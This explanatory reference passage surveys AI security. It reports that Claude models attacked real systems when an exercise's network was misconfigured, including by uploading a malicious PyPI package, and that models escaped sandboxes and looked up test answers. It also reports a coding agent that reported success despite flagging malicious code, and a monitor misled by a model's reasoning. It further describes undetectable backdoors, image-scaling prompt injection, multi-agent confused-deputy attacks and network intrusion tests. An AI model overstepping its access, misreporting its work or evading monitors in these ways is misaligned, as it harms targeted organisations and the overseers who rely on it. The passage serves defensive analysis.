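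Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any efficient test. Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of every input as a possible signature. For a bank's loan model, this could be the last few digits of the amount requested. If *h* is the original model, the backdoored model works like this:

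- if the input contains a valid signature, return the attacker's chosen answer
- otherwise, return *h*(*x*)

Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions, which most of modern cryptography also needs. Somebody who inspects the weights might notice the checker but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

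The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks that add up many waves, each of the form cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), and answer yes or no according to the sign of the total. The numbers in *g* are supposed to be random, but the attacker chooses them so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign and the answer flips. Distinguishing these numbers from random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable.

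The attacker in this construction runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A buyer therefore can't rely on testing the model, and needs evidence of who trained it and how. A proof that the supplier ran the right program is not enough unless it also covers the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Clifford and colleagues call for assurance of origin along the whole pipeline, including the compiler and the hardware. The two-parser example is a reason to include the program that loads the file as well, because a genuine signature on a file doesn't determine which network a parser will build from it.

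The second construction covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether its backdoors can survive further training. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a larger weakness in the lattice-based version. Somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the undetectable backdoor gives its owner no special power.

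Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this and works for deep networks if the first layer is random and fixed during training. Even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish the backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. But this backdoor has a different effect, letting its owner find very dissimilar inputs that produce almost the same output.

Backdoors planted by mislabelling training data are easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) observes that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. In tests on four language models, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get.

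Kaneko's result doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Kaneko doesn't discuss parsing bugs, but an incubated exploit that replaces a model's weights would give an attacker direct access to them. The attacker could then, in principle, plant a backdoor that poisoning labels could not produce.

### Shrinking an image to reveal hidden instructions

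In August 2025, Kikimora Morozova and Hussain exploited another mismatch, between the image a user sees and the image a model receives. Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk, so the model receives a prompt injection that the user never saw.

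The simplest way to shrink an image is the nearest-neighbour method, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 this way keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block, or about 6 percent of the original. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the entire image the model receives, and can use the remaining pixels to show a person something else.

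The other two common methods, bilinear and bicubic, blend neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, but they give some pixels more weight than others, which an attacker can also exploit. Software libraries implement the same method differently, so the team first had to work out which version each product used. Its open-source tool, Anamorpher, generates test images for all three methods. Before chatbots, researchers used attacks of this type against computer vision systems that required images of a fixed size.

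The team succeeded against six targets:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

On Gemini CLI, an uploaded image caused the assistant to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also depended on a permissive setting that let the assistant take any action through Zapier, a service that links apps, without asking the user for approval. Vertex AI Studio made the deception easier by displaying the original image instead of the shrunken one. The post doesn't report any response from Google or Genspark.

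Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink an image, the company recommends showing the user exactly what the model will receive. A preview would do little in an automated process where nobody looks at the images. The company considers it a stronger defence to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. The same concern may apply beyond images. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a later talk on this work, lists audio processing among the other steps where an attacker could hide instructions.

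## AI agents, and whether system controls answer AI safety concerns

In the image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI, a single assistant read the hidden instructions and sent the email. Many developers now divide such work among several AI agents in a *multi-agent system*. One agent might browse the web and another run code, while an orchestrator selects which agent acts next. Hussain examined the risks of these systems in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a July 2025 Trail of Bits post that came with a set of demonstration attacks called pajaMAS.

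### From a web page to the agent that runs code

Suppose an employee of the camera maker asks such a system to summarise a forum thread about faulty cameras, and an attacker has posted in the thread.

1. The orchestrator sends the web agent to read the thread.
2. The attacker's post contains some code, with text that looks like a technical message about what the system must do next.
3. The web agent repeats this in its report.
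4. The orchestrator trusts reports from its own agents, so it hands the code to the agent that runs programs.
5. That agent runs the code on the employee's computer.

The web agent isn't permitted to run code, and the attacker has no direct contact with the agent that is. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it on their behalf. Similarly, a caretaker with a master key might open a flat because the receptionist asked, when the receptionist was only passing on an anonymous note.

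The attack comes from Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov's *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). They tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, using two GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models from 2024. They counted an attack as successful if the system tried to run code that would give the attacker control of the computer. By the paper's averages, malicious web pages succeeded 45 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the framework and the orchestrator. Older prompt injections, which target a single agent, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time.

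Safety training in the individual agents did not reliably protect the system. In several runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In another run, the researchers asked only for a description of a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the rest of the folder unasked, found one of the attack files and ran it.

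### Hussain's rules for designing agents

The post advises developers to consider first whether they need several agents. Its basic rule for those who do is to treat every agent as potentially compromised and make sure that no single agent can bring down the whole system.

Developers should also separate privileges, so that an agent with powerful tools doesn't act on the output of a weaker one until something has checked it. Hussain suggests labelling each input with its source and adding to the label as the input moves between agents. The camera maker's system could then refuse to run any code whose label showed it came from a public forum, however convincing the web agent's report was.

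Memory needs similar limits. In one demonstration, a web page plants a false "user preference" in the web agent's memory, which makes the agent mishandle a different page later. Hussain would restrict memory to a few predefined values, so that a weather assistant, for example, could store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius".

Another rule is to avoid cycles among agents. If the code agent can publish a web page, and the web agent can read that page and call the code agent again, one malicious input can set off a chain of actions. The damage may appear long after the first compromise.

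The checks belong in the orchestration layer, the ordinary software that controls how agents pass work to one another. Asking a model to judge whether an input is safe is a weaker defence, because an attacker can manipulate that model too. In one demonstration, a model screens content from the web but fails because the malicious text arrives by a route the designers didn't think to screen.

### Safety training since 2025

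Hussain's post claimed that safety training isn't foolproof, that it works less well for agents, and that attacks succeed more often against more capable models. The last claim was doubtful as a general rule, even at the time. In Triedman and colleagues' tests on the AutoGen framework, attacks using malicious local files succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but the main web attack succeeded more often against the smaller model.

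By 2026 the trend at the leading companies was the opposite. OpenAI reports that in its tests GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the improvement also holds over longer sequences of actions. These tests measure misuse by the user, not prompt injection. On prompt injection, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan. The rate rose to 5 or 6 percent when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them.

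The claim that safety training isn't foolproof has held up. If 0.1 percent of attacks succeed, an attacker who plants instructions on a thousand pages can expect about one success if agents read them all. Training also helps little when the malicious request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 tries.

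The success rates from the 2024 models are certainly out of date, but the newer figures don't replace them because they don't measure whether one agent accepts another's claims. Anthropic still lists the risk that a system may trust a sub-agent's report more than the raw web page behind it.

### Embedding reversal at Harvey

Hussain's April 2026 article for Harvey applies similar reasoning to a model weakness that doesn't involve agents: attackers can turn embeddings back into text. Earlier methods needed specialised training data or access to the model that made the embeddings, but newer ones need neither. Hussain expects attacks to become even easier, so the defence concentrates on keeping embeddings away from attackers and limiting what a thief could get.

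Harvey keeps customers' data separate, discards the embedding of a search query as soon as it has answered the request, and uses short-lived credentials for its services. Encryption alone wouldn't be enough, because the search system has to compare unencrypted embeddings, and a bug in that system could expose them.

Hussain also rejects methods that only keep leaks within a small limit, since lawyers expect privileged material to be either protected or not. Harvey's own controls can't guarantee full protection either, because the software that separates customers could have a bug.

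### Harm without an attacker

Hussain's 2024 outline for BSides Las Vegas contrasted "AI doomerism" with more familiar security problems. Applying that contrast to the cases below is this reference's analysis, not Hussain's.

The exploits in the outline all need an attacker, but many AI safety researchers worry that a capable model could do serious harm on its own. Developers reward behaviour that scores well in training rather than writing a model's aims line by line, and a model can learn to score well in ways they would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A more capable model can find more of these ways. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment) to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In the worst case researchers describe, models more capable than people pursue aims nobody intended, and nobody can stop them.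 Fixing every bug in how programs load model files would not remove this danger.

System controls can still limit the damage, whether it starts with an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. For example, an agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox. Hussain's rule to treat every agent as potentially compromised therefore covers misbehaving models as well as hijacked ones. Researchers in *AI control*, a branch of AI safety, make the same assumption when they design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

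Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue separately, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), that whether an output is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A shop and a fraudster might ask for the same persuasive email, so the better defence may be a filter that checks the links in incoming mail. Like Hussain, they think it is a mistake to assess a model apart from its surroundings. But this example concerns people misusing a model, and a mail filter won't stop a model that breaks into the mail server on its own initiative.

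In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Hussain and Rishi Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. One can therefore prioritise defences outside the model without dismissing concern about very capable models.

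### The Anthropic incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard for such tests.

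In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. This is the sort of supply-chain attack Hussain warns about, with a model as the attacker.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its actions, Anthropic altered the evidence at points in the record and reran the model from there. Stronger evidence that the internet was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

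Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That supports Hussain's view, since a misconfigured network is a familiar security concern. But the company also found the models' conduct reckless, and calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense".

Later simulations suggest how much the model matters when the gap exists. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Some models also correctly recognized that the scenario was a simulation.

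Another simulation copied parts of the OpenAI breakout that Khlaaf blamed on poor security engineering. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38 percent of runs. Every model faced the same weak barriers, so the difference in behavior came from training. This is the best evidence here against treating such breakouts purely as failures of systems security.

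The incidents also support Hussain's warning about using models as guards. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that its targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour reliably.

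### A hardened network fails

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could break into a well-defended target without help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers prepared a threat model, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately include a way in. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

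| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

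AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes in Zero Energy that its designers had not intentionally placed there, even though specialists had reviewed the design. This is bad news for anyone who relies on a boundary alone. A sandbox for one agent may still contain a model, because it is much smaller than a company network and offers fewer ways through, but a developer shouldn't treat a careful security review as proof that a capable model can't get out.

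The test measured what the models could do when told to attack. It did not measure whether they would attack without permission, but in September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The result also makes Hussain's familiar concerns more urgent. If a model can find and combine a network's weaknesses for $168, a company can't assume its remaining bugs are too tedious to exploit. Its defenders could use similar models to look for those bugs first.

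### Combining containment with training

In its containment article, Anthropic describes how it tries to combine the two kinds of protection. It advises restricting the environment first and then shaping the model's behaviour. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, originally had to approve each risky action, but they approved about 93 percent of requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. A sandbox that blocked network access by default reduced requests by 84 percent.

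Some of the failures resemble those in Hussain's audits. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could hide a command in the file and have it run immediately. As with YOLOv7's configuration files, Claude Code acted on input it should have treated as untrusted. Anthropic has since changed it to ask first.

In another case, a malicious file caused Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the product needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work. In the company's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic now checks which account a request belongs to as well as where it is going.

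A boundary also can't prevent harm that an agent does with the access it needs for its job. For example, Cowork can damage the files in any folder a user allows it to edit. Training and monitoring have to help prevent this kind of harm, although the classifier Anthropic uses in Claude Code to stop overeager actions misses about 17 percent of them.

Isolating an AI agent can make it harder to monitor. Anthropic's Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. This isolation also keeps out the security software that companies use to watch for intruders. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.
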